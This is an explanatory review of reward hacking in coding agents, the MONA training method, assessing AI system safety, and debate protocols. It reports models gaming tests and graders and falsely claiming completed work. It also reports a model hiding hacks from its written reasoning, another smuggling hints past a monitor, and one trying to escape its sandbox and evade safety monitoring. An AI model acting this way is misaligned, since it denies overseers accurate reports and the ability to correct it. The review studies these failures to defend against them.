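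A supervisor might give up six points of accuracy to get reasons that somebody can check. But Mule and colleagues rewarded the verdict, and a correct verdict doesn't show that the stated reasons produced it. The more accurate model gives no reasons, so a supervisor can check only its record.

### What each signal can teach

Citations, expert preferences, rubrics and experimental results each capture part of what makes research good, but each also allows a different way to score well without doing good research.

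| Signal | What it can teach | A cheap way to score well |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | What other scientists will notice and build on | Choose a fashionable topic and promise a lot |
| Expert preferences | What experienced researchers think is worth doing | Suit the judges' habits, or hide flaws that take time to find |
| Rubrics | What a complete plan should contain | Mention every criterion and add needless detail |
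| Benchmark results | Which method works better on an existing test | Choose a test that suits the method |

There is already some evidence that models would learn the judges' habits. Baig and colleagues gave models examples of the researchers' earlier scores, along with the rubric. Kimi K3's accuracy rose from 59% to 66%, but Opus 5's fell from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations often relied on simple patterns, such as one researcher's dislike of projects that use a lot of synthetic data. Such patterns can help predict that researcher's next score but are little help in judging which research matters.

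The risk also depends on how the model is used. A model that predicts citations for existing papers, like a network that reads X-rays, can exploit only patterns already in the data. Once another model writes ideas to score highly with it, that second model can search for whatever the judge overrates. Good accuracy on published papers is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe to train against. Tong and colleagues' judge and Wen and colleagues' predictor would both need testing on ideas that a model had written to score well with them.

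Experimental results are the hardest of these signals to fake, but they cover only part of taste. They can show that one method beats another on a benchmark, but not that the benchmark was worth improving on. The 43 projects in Si and colleagues' study took about 4,400 hours of work, which cost roughly $114,000 at the rates the team paid, before computing and reviews. Training on thousands of ideas this way would be far too expensive, but a developer could afford to use experiments as an occasional check on a cheaper signal. The developer could carry out a random sample of the ideas that a judge had scored, including some it had rejected, and see whether the scores predicted the results.

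Agents that run experiments on a computer should greatly reduce the work such checks take. They will help less with medical trials, or with safety research on systems that don't exist yet. In those areas, weak research taste could hold back automated research even if experiments took almost no work to run.

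## Coding agents rewarded for results or for steps approved in advance

Checking a computer program seems much easier than judging a research idea. A developer can write tests that each pair an input with the correct output, and a computer can run them in seconds. AI companies therefore train models on large numbers of programming tasks and reward them for passing the tests. But agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) can often pass the tests without doing the task. Foresight approval is meant to reduce this kind of cheating by having an overseer reward each step before anyone sees its results.

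### Passing the tests without solving the problem

Suppose an agent has to write a program that recognises prime numbers, and the tests use 7, 12 and 31. A program that accepts only 7 and 31 will pass. If the agent can open the test file, it can also change the tests. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, built a set of programming problems that allow both kinds of cheating. They compared three ways to detect it: extra tests that the agent never sees, a check for edits to the test files, and a language model that judges the agent's work. The language model was very good at spotting clear cases, and the extra tests improved detection only slightly. The prime-number program would fail a hidden test that used 13, but a genuine attempt with a bug can fail hidden tests too, so a failure is weak evidence of cheating.

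Looking only at suspiciously high scores doesn't work well either. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, searched for cheating by OpenAI's o3 model. On one set of tasks, its staff first read the runs with unusually high scores and found cheating in three families of tasks. They then read every run in those families and found far more, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so hadn't produced high scores. On another set, a successful cheat could score no higher than a good solution, so METR had another model flag suspicious runs. Both methods also flagged many innocent runs.

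By late 2026, cheating rates differed greatly between models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, tested agents in 25 scenarios for its Frontier Hazard Tracker. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports the lowest rates, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* also gives the highest.

| Model | Developer | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|---|
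| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Most published safety data on AI models comes from their developers. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations and controls what it publishes, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

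The best result is a big improvement on the worst, but Gray Swan thinks developers should aim for a rate very close to zero, because agents have many chances to cheat each day. If an agent cheats 0.8% of the time and each chance is independent, it has a 55% probability of cheating at least once in 100 chances. At 4.1%, the probability is above 98%.

Telling agents not to cheat does not reliably stop them. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to work on and instructed them not to cheat. One agent found a flaw in the grader, and the trick spread through the group in 27 minutes. 14% of the agents cheated, and about a quarter reported the cheating. Agents can exploit the grading software even in mathematics, where results are supposed to be easy to check.

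### What successful cheating teaches a model

In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) concludes that cheats that work during reinforcement learning tend to recur. Rogero adds that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, and that models may cheat more severely when they get stuck or when someone has blocked an easier route.

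Training can reward a cheat only after the model has tried it, though, and some models rarely do. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 programming problems with 26 types of loophole. Alibaba's Qwen 3 models learned to use the loopholes very slowly unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for some. The researchers suspect that Qwen models don't readily generalize cheating from one problem to the next. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalized it much more easily after training on examples of cheating. So premise 4 of the pessimistic argument, that outcome supervision invites reward hacking, is more true of some models than of others.

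Loopholes are also hard to keep out of training tasks. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* summarises a statement that Anthropic published in August 2026. In February, the company noticed signs of reward hacking while training Claude Mythos Preview and undid three days of training. In April, it stopped changing its training environments (each a task plus the software that runs and grades it) for about a month to review them. More than 10% of the environments in use had a fault, such as a reward that models could hack, a broken task or a wrong setting.

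The bigger worry is that a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks may also learn to misbehave elsewhere. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers trained a model further on artificial documents about reward hacking, then on real programming environments from the company's own work. Once the model was cheating successfully in more than 2% of attempts, its misbehaviour increased on all six tests for wider problems. When the researchers discouraged cheating in a comparison run in the same environments, misbehaviour on these tests did not increase.

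Anthropic followed this up in 2026 by deliberately training a model on 80 real environments that the company knew or believed to be hackable. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment, attack other organisations' computers, change its own reward function and get round safety monitoring. ITmedia reports that it behaved more dangerously than it had before this training, and more dangerously than Anthropic's public models.

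However, the damage seems to have been narrower than in 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the model, which the researchers called Hacker Opus, was no worse than the ordinary version on tasks unrelated to hacking or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet when someone tried to persuade it to. But it would do such things if the prompt said that its work would be graded and it could see the grader. Apparently it had learned a separate way of behaving for graded tasks.

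This is only partly reassuring. The artificial documents may explain why the earlier model got worse more broadly, so a company that avoids them might see only the narrow effect. But an agent could easily mistake a lot of ordinary work for a graded task, since the code it writes for customers usually comes with tests too. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes further experiments in which models carried learned shortcuts over to new tasks and used them more often as they became more capable. More capable models don't necessarily cheat more, though, since OpenAI's newest model had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's results.

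### Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

Models usually write out their reasoning before they act, and a model that plans to cheat will often write that down. Training against such plans directly can backfire badly, as it did in a small training run at Google, where a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. But features of the solutions that usually indicate hacking became 26% more common.

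The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number left unmentioned would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 out of every 100 hacks at the start to 46 out of 126 at the end. In a similar run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so pressure on the reasoning probably caused the rise in the first run.

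Google didn't use this run for any product. *Gemini 4 Argon*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's policy of not training directly against its monitors or using their findings as a training signal. Google considers reading a model's reasoning one of its most effective ways to catch misbehaviour, and it would lose that if models learned to leave misbehaviour out of their reasoning.

*MONA* warned in 2025 that training against a weak monitor is like treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the failures that survive are the ones the monitor can't detect. In its example, an agent trained to make money discovers that it can send out ransomware. A scanner that checks outgoing code would catch this at first. But if the scanner's alarms also lower the agent's reward, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner no longer recognises it.

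### Cutting the link between a step and its consequences

Researchers at Google DeepMind developed MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) for cases in which overseers can't detect cheating. They distinguish two kinds of reward hacking. In single-step reward hacking, one undesirable action earns a high reward. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent needs at least two steps to get an undeserved reward. For example, it might write very easy tests and then write a bad program that passes them but would fail proper tests.

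Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because a later reward also reinforces the steps that led to it. At step i, it favours the action that maximises the expected value of

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

Here r is the reward at each step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can give later rewards less weight. MONA instead favours the action that maximises

rᵢ + Aᵢ

where Aᵢ is foresight approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. No later reward appears in this formula, so a step earns nothing extra for setting up a hack that the overseer didn't foresee.

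Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose the overseer scores tests for correctness only, so easy tests and thorough tests both get 0.9. The agent can then write a program that passes all of the easy tests or 60% of the thorough ones. With γ = 1, the two methods reward the first step like this:

| First step | Score for the tests | Later score for the program | Ordinary training | MONA |
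|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Easy tests | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training pushes the agent towards easy tests, while MONA doesn't push it towards either easy or thorough ones. MONA would push it towards thorough tests if the overseer also gave credit for covering the problem well. But if easy tests are slightly more likely to be correct, even MONA will push the agent slightly towards them. That bias comes from how the overseer scores a single step, so shortening the agent's planning can't correct it.

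"Myopic" describes the training, not necessarily the agent's behaviour. An overseer can approve a step because they expect it to be useful in a week, and the agent can learn to take such steps. Its foresight then comes from the overseer's judgement instead of from trial and error.

Under MONA, an overseer can judge a step without breaking it down further or giving reasons, so an experienced programmer's sense that a plan is sound can be enough. The task must still be divided into steps, but these can be large, and most work on a computer divides naturally into commands, messages or proposals. MONA relaxes the need for human-checkable steps but doesn't remove it, because someone must still be able to judge each step, and the approved steps must together complete the task.

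### An agent that writes its own tests

The main experiment in *MONA* used Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller language models at the time. The model read a description of a programming problem and then took two steps:

1. It wrote ten tests. Another language model scored them from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, but ignored how well they covered the problem.
2. It wrote a program, which earned up to 1 depending on how many of those tests it passed, with a small penalty for long code.

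The researchers ran ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA ten times each, with the same scores available to both. The only difference was whether the program's score could influence how the model learned to write tests. They then checked the programs against a separate set of high-quality tests not used in training.

With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, then programs that passed them without solving the whole problem. It earned a high measured reward, but its programs did badly on the separate tests. With MONA, the model earned a lower measured reward but wrote better programs, so a developer who had only the training scores would have chosen the wrong method. Models tried writing trivial tests during training under both methods, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

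The comparison is convincing because neither method had extra information about cheating. But the set-up was rather artificial. The model could already solve most such problems, so to leave room for improvement the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer and write an incorrect solution. They believe this subtly changed how it learned. The two-step task is also very short compared with the hours of work companies now give to agents.

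### A camera and two boxes

To study longer plans, the researchers built a simple simulation in which an agent moves around a grid with two boxes and a hole. They want it to push one box into the hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the run when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. It can therefore score higher by blocking the camera with a box, then pushing both boxes into the hole. For example, an agent that pushes in one box as intended in 10 moves scores 0.90, while one that blocks the camera and pushes in both in 30 moves scores 1.70.

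The researchers varied the training horizon, meaning how many moves ahead counted in training. With a horizon of one move and accurate approval, the agent pushed in one box and the run ended as intended. With a longer horizon, it learned to block the camera. The researchers then added random errors to the approval, to imitate an overseer with poor foresight. The agent now needed a longer horizon to do the job well, but even with large errors, it did well without cheating at some intermediate horizon.

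MONA and ordinary training are the two ends of a scale. A developer can choose a point between them by counting the actual rewards for the next few steps and relying on approval for everything after that. The right number of steps may be hard to find in practice, because counting rewards over more steps tends to raise both performance and the risk of cheating. The researchers could see when the agent in their simulation had blocked the camera, but a developer who can't detect the cheating would see only a higher score.

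The approval in this experiment was also unusually well informed. The researchers calculated it from the behaviour of an agent that already did what they wanted, then made it less accurate. Similarly, the teacher's labels in the parity puzzle were so useful because the teacher already knew the answer. On a real project, the person giving approval may never have seen a good solution.

### When approval depends on outcomes

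In a third experiment, ordinary training taught a model to get forbidden information past a monitor and use it in loan decisions, whereas MONA did not. But the cheating came back when the researchers changed the source of approval. They had a frozen model, which was no longer learning, finish each task after the first step and used the result as the approval for that step. This is close to scoring steps by how often a model succeeds from them. The model in training soon learned to hide hints in the tone of its first step, and the frozen model responded to them.

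The training still had a horizon of only one step, so a short horizon isn't enough to prevent multi-step hacking. Approval must also reflect whether the step seems like a good idea and must not depend on what happened afterwards. This rules out most automatic ways of scoring steps, including those that have replaced human labellers in mathematics.

*MONA* ranks several sources of approval by how safe they are. The table lists them with the safest first.

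| Who or what supplies the approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The overseer asks whether the step would help the overseer finish the task | It rejects plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on | It rejects steps whose benefits the overseer can't see |
| A prediction market or research team makes the prediction | They may foresee that a hack will pay and rate it highly |
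| The overseer finishes the task and sees the result | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulation | The agent can learn any hack that works in the simulation |
| The agent finishes the task for real | It is the same as ordinary outcome supervision |

The researchers expect the second option to be right in many cases and used it in their main experiments. With the third option, traders in a prediction market make money by predicting the agent's reward correctly. If they notice the agent setting up a hack, they will bet on a high reward without necessarily telling anyone why. The overseer would then approve the hack because the market had been accurate.

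Deciding well whether to approve a step can take a lot of work. The overseer could commission a research project to decide whether one step was wise, as long as the project doesn't observe what happened after the agent took it. That much work is practical for a few important decisions, but not for the thousands of small ones an agent makes in a day.

### Hacks that fit inside one step

MONA doesn't prevent single-step reward hacking. In the test-writing experiment, the model could still have written a program that checks which test is running and prints the stored answer. That takes only one step, so a short horizon doesn't discourage it. Likewise, a chatbot can earn a high rating by flattering the user in a single reply.

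The researchers argue that overseers can usually detect such hacks more easily than hacks spread over many steps, and they recommend combining MONA with other methods for improving human judgement. Their claim about detection is plausible for stored answers, which a reviewer can see in the code, but less so for research proposals. Each proposal in Si and colleagues' project was in effect a single step, yet the experts overrated AI-written ideas until somebody had carried them out.

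An agent could explain why its step is a good idea before the overseer decides. Explanations would give the overseer useful information, but training would then also reward persuasive ones, including misleading ones wherever the overseer can't check the facts. *MONA* acknowledges that explanations can make single-step hacking more likely. It also proves that, under its assumptions, an agent trained this way has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval but none to influence later rewards. The agent can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step, but it gains nothing by preparing to mislead the overseer about later steps.

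The size of a step therefore matters. An overseer can closely examine a step that is one command, but a step like "rewrite the payment system" may contain hundreds of changes, any of which could hide a hack. The researchers advise making each step small enough that an overseer can evaluate it accurately and the agent can't do unacceptable damage within it. The second limit could be severe for a very capable agent, which might do serious harm with a single message. Smaller steps also give the overseer more to judge and make it harder to see what each one contributes.

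Removing a reward for cheating also doesn't ensure that an agent won't cheat. A model that learned to cheat elsewhere, like Hacker Opus, may continue to do so. Some researchers worry that MONA could produce agents with long-term aims. To win approval, an agent has to predict what the overseer expects to happen later, so caring about later events may help it choose steps that the overseer likes. Training wouldn't correct this while the agent's aims and the overseer's wishes led to the same steps. They might lead to different steps only in a new situation, where even one harmful step could be unacceptable.

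### Useful steps that an overseer can't recognise

Even if an agent is perfectly honest, an overseer may be unable to judge how useful its proposed steps are. Suppose an agent has spent six hours tracing a fault in a payment system and now proposes to record exactly when one type of message arrives. After everything it has tried, this may be the one measurement that will reveal the fault. An overseer who hasn't followed the work can confirm that the measurement is harmless and sensible, but can't tell whether it is more useful than the many other measurements that are too.

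Foresight approval requires the overseer to veto bad steps and also to score this measurement above the thousand that lead nowhere. Otherwise, training won't teach the agent to prefer it. To score it that way, the overseer might have to repeat much of the six hours' work. If the overseer judges more quickly, the agent will learn to propose steps that look good to someone without the context. Some of the maths solutions that OpenAI's labellers approved step by step got stuck for a similar reason.

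Steps that gather information are especially hard to judge, because their value depends on what the agent already suspects and what it will do with each possible result, and much of that may never be written down. A plumber can learn something useful by tapping a pipe and listening, but a supervisor who sees only the tapping would have trouble saying why that pipe was the right one.

Foresight approval would also lose steps like AlphaGo's Move 37, which are good for reasons that people can't follow in advance. Critics of this kind of training doubt that an agent limited to steps an overseer can recognise as useful could do much difficult work, and a company that accepted the limit could lose out to one that didn't.

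The DeepMind researchers present MONA as a trade-off in which the developer gives up some performance in return for better evidence that the agent's plans are harmless. The agent can't learn strategies beyond its overseer's understanding, whether harmful or brilliant. The researchers think it could still be much better than its overseer, because people can often recognise a good plan that they couldn't have thought of.

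That reply works well for short plans, but the payment system is a harder case because the overseer sees only one step of a long investigation. How much performance MONA loses probably depends mostly on how much context an overseer can absorb with reasonable effort. Two-step programming problems can't settle this, because the overseer needs hardly any context to judge them.

In 2025, *MONA* advised against using its method for the systems of the time. It argued that developers could still notice most reward hacking and correct it before it did serious harm, so better monitoring was the easier option. Gray Swan's best results have since suggested that developers can greatly reduce cheating by other means, but Google's accident shows how easily training can hide it, which complicates the case for monitoring. *MONA* recommends using its method sooner where even a low rate of disguised failures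 would be unacceptable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all.

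## Deciding whether a new AI system is safe

When a coding agent cheats on its tests, somebody can usually run the program later and find that it doesn't work. Finding out whether a new, very capable AI system is safe to release is much harder. There are no agreed steps for doing so. Releasing the system and watching what it does would show whether it is safe, but that would be too late if it were dangerous.

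### What a safety assessment has to judge

A leading proposal is to have AI systems do much of this work. Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents studies how to align the next. The research ends in a safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next system is scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden aim. If that probability is low enough, the company releases the new system, which then helps to assess its own successor. A mistake in one assessment could affect all the later ones.

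For the sake of argument, Bowkis and colleagues assume that the first agents aren't scheming. They argue that the plan could still produce a convincing but badly mistaken assessment, because it depends on judgements that people tend to get wrong.

The most basic question is how well a test predicts real behaviour. Researchers can check whether a system lies in a staged conversation, or train a small model to misbehave and see whether their methods detect it. Somebody must then judge what the results imply about a more capable system in situations nobody has tried. They must also combine many such results and use research taste to choose what to study next.

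Some work that looks routine also requires judgement. In automated red teaming, an agent tries to provoke another system into misbehaving. The agent has to decide which behaviours to look for, build a suitable scenario and interpret ambiguous responses. A poor choice at any step can make a dangerous system look safe, even if the code runs perfectly.

### Why reviewers could miss the mistakes

Scientists often make bad judgements, but in fields like physics, later experiments tend to expose them. An overoptimistic safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anything exposed the mistake. To prevent that, reviewers would have to catch the mistake by reading the research, and training agents on reviewers' approval makes such mistakes harder to catch.

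Some invented numbers show why. Suppose an agent makes ten obvious errors and ten subtle ones in every hundred reports. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, and training discourages whatever they catch. If it removes nine of the obvious errors and one of the subtle ones, the totals change like this:

| Errors per hundred reports | Before training | After training |
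|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 10 | 1 |
| Subtle | 10 | 9 |
| Caught by reviewers | 10 | 1.8 |
| Missed by reviewers | 10 | 8.2 |

Reviewers now find 82% fewer errors, but the number they miss has fallen by only 18%. A company that measured progress by the errors its reviewers found would greatly overestimate it. If training also made the agent's reports more persuasive, the number of missed errors could even rise.

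Bowkis and colleagues give several other reasons to expect trouble. AI agents make mistakes that people wouldn't, so reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might store a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the system that it is being tested. Agents can also produce far more research than people can read carefully. They may eventually design their own measures of alignment, and a flaw in one of these would affect all the research that relied on it. Arguments about a superhuman system might also use concepts that people can't follow.

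Most of this argument concerns future systems, and there is little direct evidence about it. Current models do misreport their work on hard tasks. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on impossible coding tasks, the model falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. These false reports are fairly easy to catch, but the argument is about errors that reviewers miss, which are difficult to count because they go unnoticed.

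### Feedback that is safe to collect

In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Griffin describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is to get. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but the drug may kill them. Testing it in a petri dish is safe but may reveal little about its effects in a person.

Someone training an AI system to make money can move along this scale gradually. The system could trade with pretend money, then with real money, and finally try to raise the value of a company by any legal means. Each stage gives more direct feedback but carries more financial and legal risk. Even at the last stage, a reckless company might get several chances to learn from failure. Research on making AI more capable is similar, because a good idea eventually improves benchmark scores.

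The direct test of alignment research would be to release a superhuman system that might be misaligned, which isn't safe. Safer tests use weaker systems or depend on whether the research looks good to people. If alignment remains harder to test than capabilities, capabilities could advance faster than alignment even if alignment is solvable.

How much the difference matters depends largely on how much researchers can learn about stronger systems from weaker ones. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, most of the lessons will probably carry over. That is less likely if capabilities improve in large jumps. Griffin presents this as an open disagreement.

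### Ten studies and one shared assumption

A safety assessment would probably combine many studies, and it matters a great deal whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a company runs ten studies on a new system. A safe system passes each one with probability 0.9 and an unsafe system with probability 0.3. This system passes all ten. The results change the odds that it is safe as follows:

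odds after = odds before × P(results if safe) / P(results if unsafe)

If the studies are independent, each pass multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.3 = 3, so ten passes multiply them by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Someone who started at even odds would end at about 59,000 to 1 in favour of safety.

Now suppose that all ten studies assume the system can't tell a test from real use. There is a 10% chance that this assumption is false. If it is, an unsafe system behaves well whenever it notices a test, and passes each study with probability 0.9, just as a safe one does. The probabilities of ten passes are then

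P(ten passes if safe) = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349

P(ten passes if unsafe) = 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.0349

The odds are now only about 10 to 1 in favor of safety, which means the chance that the system is unsafe is about 9%, compared with 0.002% when the studies were treated as independent. Every study may have been done well, with the error entirely in how they were combined.

More studies of the same kind would hardly help. Three passes already give odds of 7.5 to 1 that the system is safe, and a hundred passes would give no more than 10 to 1. But if the company could reduce the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 1%, ten passes would give odds of about 100 to 1. After the first few studies, the money is better spent on testing the assumption. Ten passes would actually raise the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 18%, because an unsafe system would be very unlikely to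 pass all ten studies if the assumption were true.

Assessors can't assign a probability to an assumption they haven't noticed. Bowkis and colleagues expect hidden connections between studies to be common, because the research agents share training data, the reviewers share biases and the field shares methods. A new ability can also undermine many studies at once. For example, a system might learn to influence its own training, which earlier studies had assumed was impossible. Basing the assessment on a few key papers would simplify the calculation, but assessors would have to choose the right ones. Safety engineers sometimes use Bayesian networks, diagrams that record how claims depend on one another, but these can include only known connections.

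### Judging an argument one piece at a time

If nobody can reliably judge a safety assessment as a whole, people might still be able to judge the argument for it in pieces. Ought (2020) tried this with arguments about film reviews by Roger Ebert:

1. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations.
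2. The expert supported the claim, even if it was false, with smaller claims and short quotations.
3. Another expert added quotations that counted against the argument.
4. Several people each judged one piece of the argument without seeing the other pieces.
5. The argument passed only if every piece passed.

In their most detailed version, the arguments had about four pieces each. With the most favourable settings for combining the judgements, 11 of the 49 arguments passed, and ten of those supported true claims. But the arguments for 14 of the 24 true claims failed. The method was right 69% of the time, whereas rejecting every argument would have been right 51% of the time. The researchers chose those settings after seeing the results, and another reasonable choice gave 59%. People's judgements of the same piece also varied widely.

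Many of the pieces were still hard to judge. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, Ebert called them "rich kids" and "brats", by which he meant immature adults. This was clear from the review as a whole but hard to show with a short quotation. People also often failed to notice that evidence was missing. Some true claims failed because whole paragraphs supported them but no single sentence did.

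Ought expected larger arguments, better instructions and written rebuttals to help. The experiment was exploratory and too small to show whether splitting the arguments further improved the results. But film reviews are short and easy to understand, so the difficulties are discouraging for anyone hoping to judge a safety assessment this way.

### Debate and arguments that hide their flaws

Checking every piece of a long argument would take too much work. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate a claim while a person judges only the point where they end up disagreeing. Suppose one system has written a large change to some software, and the other says that one function returns the wrong value. They might narrow the dispute down to which version of a library is installed. The judge can check that in a minute without understanding the rest of the code.

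Debate depends on the honest debater being able to find the flaw in a dishonest argument. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Such an argument is simple to construct. To defend a false claim, the debater picks another statement, A, that is about as likely to be true as false. The debater then asserts that A is true, and that if A is true, so is the claim. Exactly one of these assertions is false, but an opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. The debater can defend both assertions in the same way, which produces four assertions, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and only one is false.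 A judge who checked 100 of them at random would have about a 10% chance of finding it.

In a debate, an honest argument can be as long as a dishonest one, and a single error could ruin either. One debater tells the judge that there is probably a flaw somewhere, and the other says there probably isn't. Every assertion the judge checks in the honest argument turns out to be true, but so does almost every assertion in the dishonest one.

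The honest debater may be certain that a conclusion is false and still be unable to find the flaw in the argument for it. For example, a standard test quickly shows that the very large number RSA-2048 isn't prime, but nobody knows its factors. Someone can argue that it is prime by choosing a suitable number X and saying that RSA-2048 has no prime factors below X and none above it. An opponent would have to find a factor to show which statement is wrong.

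The problem is especially bad for tacit judgements. An experienced physicist may distrust an argument because that kind of approach usually goes wrong, but this won't persuade a judge who lacks the experience. Barnes and Christiano think experts can be justifiably 90% confident in far more answers than they could prove to a layperson step by step. Debate is designed to check step-by-step reasoning, so they suggest looking at other methods, such as imitative generalisation, for knowledge that comes from patterns in data.

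### Asking for probabilities instead of a flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the honest debater no longer has to find the flaw:

1. The prover answers a question and splits the argument for the answer into a few smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each claim is true.
3. The prover chooses one claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
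4. They repeat this with the chosen claim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

In each round, the prover gains points for correctly saying which way the estimator was wrong and loses points for getting the direction wrong. The larger the estimator's error, the more points the prover gains or loses.

Suppose a dishonest prover splits an argument into ten claims, of which exactly one is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator can say that one claim is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover objects that 90% is too low for the third claim, there is a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 and a 10% chance of losing 0.9:

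0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Objecting that 90% is too high also gives zero on average, so the prover gains nothing by hiding a flaw that neither side can find. In the older form of debate, the opponent would have had to pick a claim to attack, and nine times out of ten it would have picked a true one.

The drawback is that the estimator can also defeat some true arguments by being slightly doubtful about every claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest prover to use an argument that is stable, which means that

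P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

Here ε is the largest chance that any one of the claims is wrong, and ρ measures how fragile the argument is. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. But if an argument needs all of 1,000 claims to be true, ρ is 1,000, and a 0.1% chance of error in each claim could make the argument fail.

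Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover with a stable argument can win, and that an estimator can keep a dishonest prover from winning without vastly more computing power. If all the available arguments are unstable, the method rejects the answer even if it is true. In a safety assessment, wrongly rejecting an answer is better than wrongly accepting one, but it may leave a company unable to show that a safe system is safe. Three of the researchers found and fixed an error in how an earlier version of the main theorem defined stability.

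The method can represent studies that share an assumption, because the estimator gives probabilities for combinations of claims as well as for single claims. But q claims have 2^q combinations, and the proof's upper bound on the estimator's work grows with 2^(3q). For ten claims that factor is about a billion, so the method suits arguments that split into only a few claims at a time. It also relies on people judging the final claims correctly.

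In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator under rules like these to answer questions about long passages of text. The training failed to produce truthful reasoning, and the models settled into useless strategies or exploited weaknesses in the estimator. Guan and Hou blame a basic mismatch between the theory and how networks learn. But their model had only about a billion parameters, and before training it sometimes failed to give a valid probability. The experiment shows that training can fail even under good rules, but it is weak evidence about larger models.

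### What debate does in training

A much larger experiment at Google DeepMind used a simpler form of debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure the results. In the ordinary version, the judge read each solution and decided whether it was correct. In the debate version, a second copy of the model first wrote a short critique. The judge voted eight times, and if six of the eight votes favoured the solution, its writer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

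Without the critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. With the critic, accuracy rose more slowly but stayed near its peak of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without debate and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two figures. The steadiness matters more than the higher accuracy, because a developer who lacks the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

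The critic learned to fool the judge too. In a blog post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the critic wrote in capital letters and insisted that solutions contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every debate. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved this, but could also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. The researchers have not yet tested the method on fuzzy tasks.

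When Kenton and colleagues used an even weaker judge, the model learned to fool it faster, but letting the writer reply to the critique made up for this. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) also found that extra rounds made the judge harder to fool. But in its experiments, a critic that improved along with the writer was hardly better than a fixed one, so much of the benefit may come simply from showing the judge a critique.

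### When smaller parts are worth judging

The last disputed step in a mathematical argument usually has a right answer, but the last question in a safety assessment might be how relevant an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model is to a large new one. Experts could disagree about that too. Bowkis and colleagues therefore say that splitting up the assessment helps only if each part is easier to judge than the whole.

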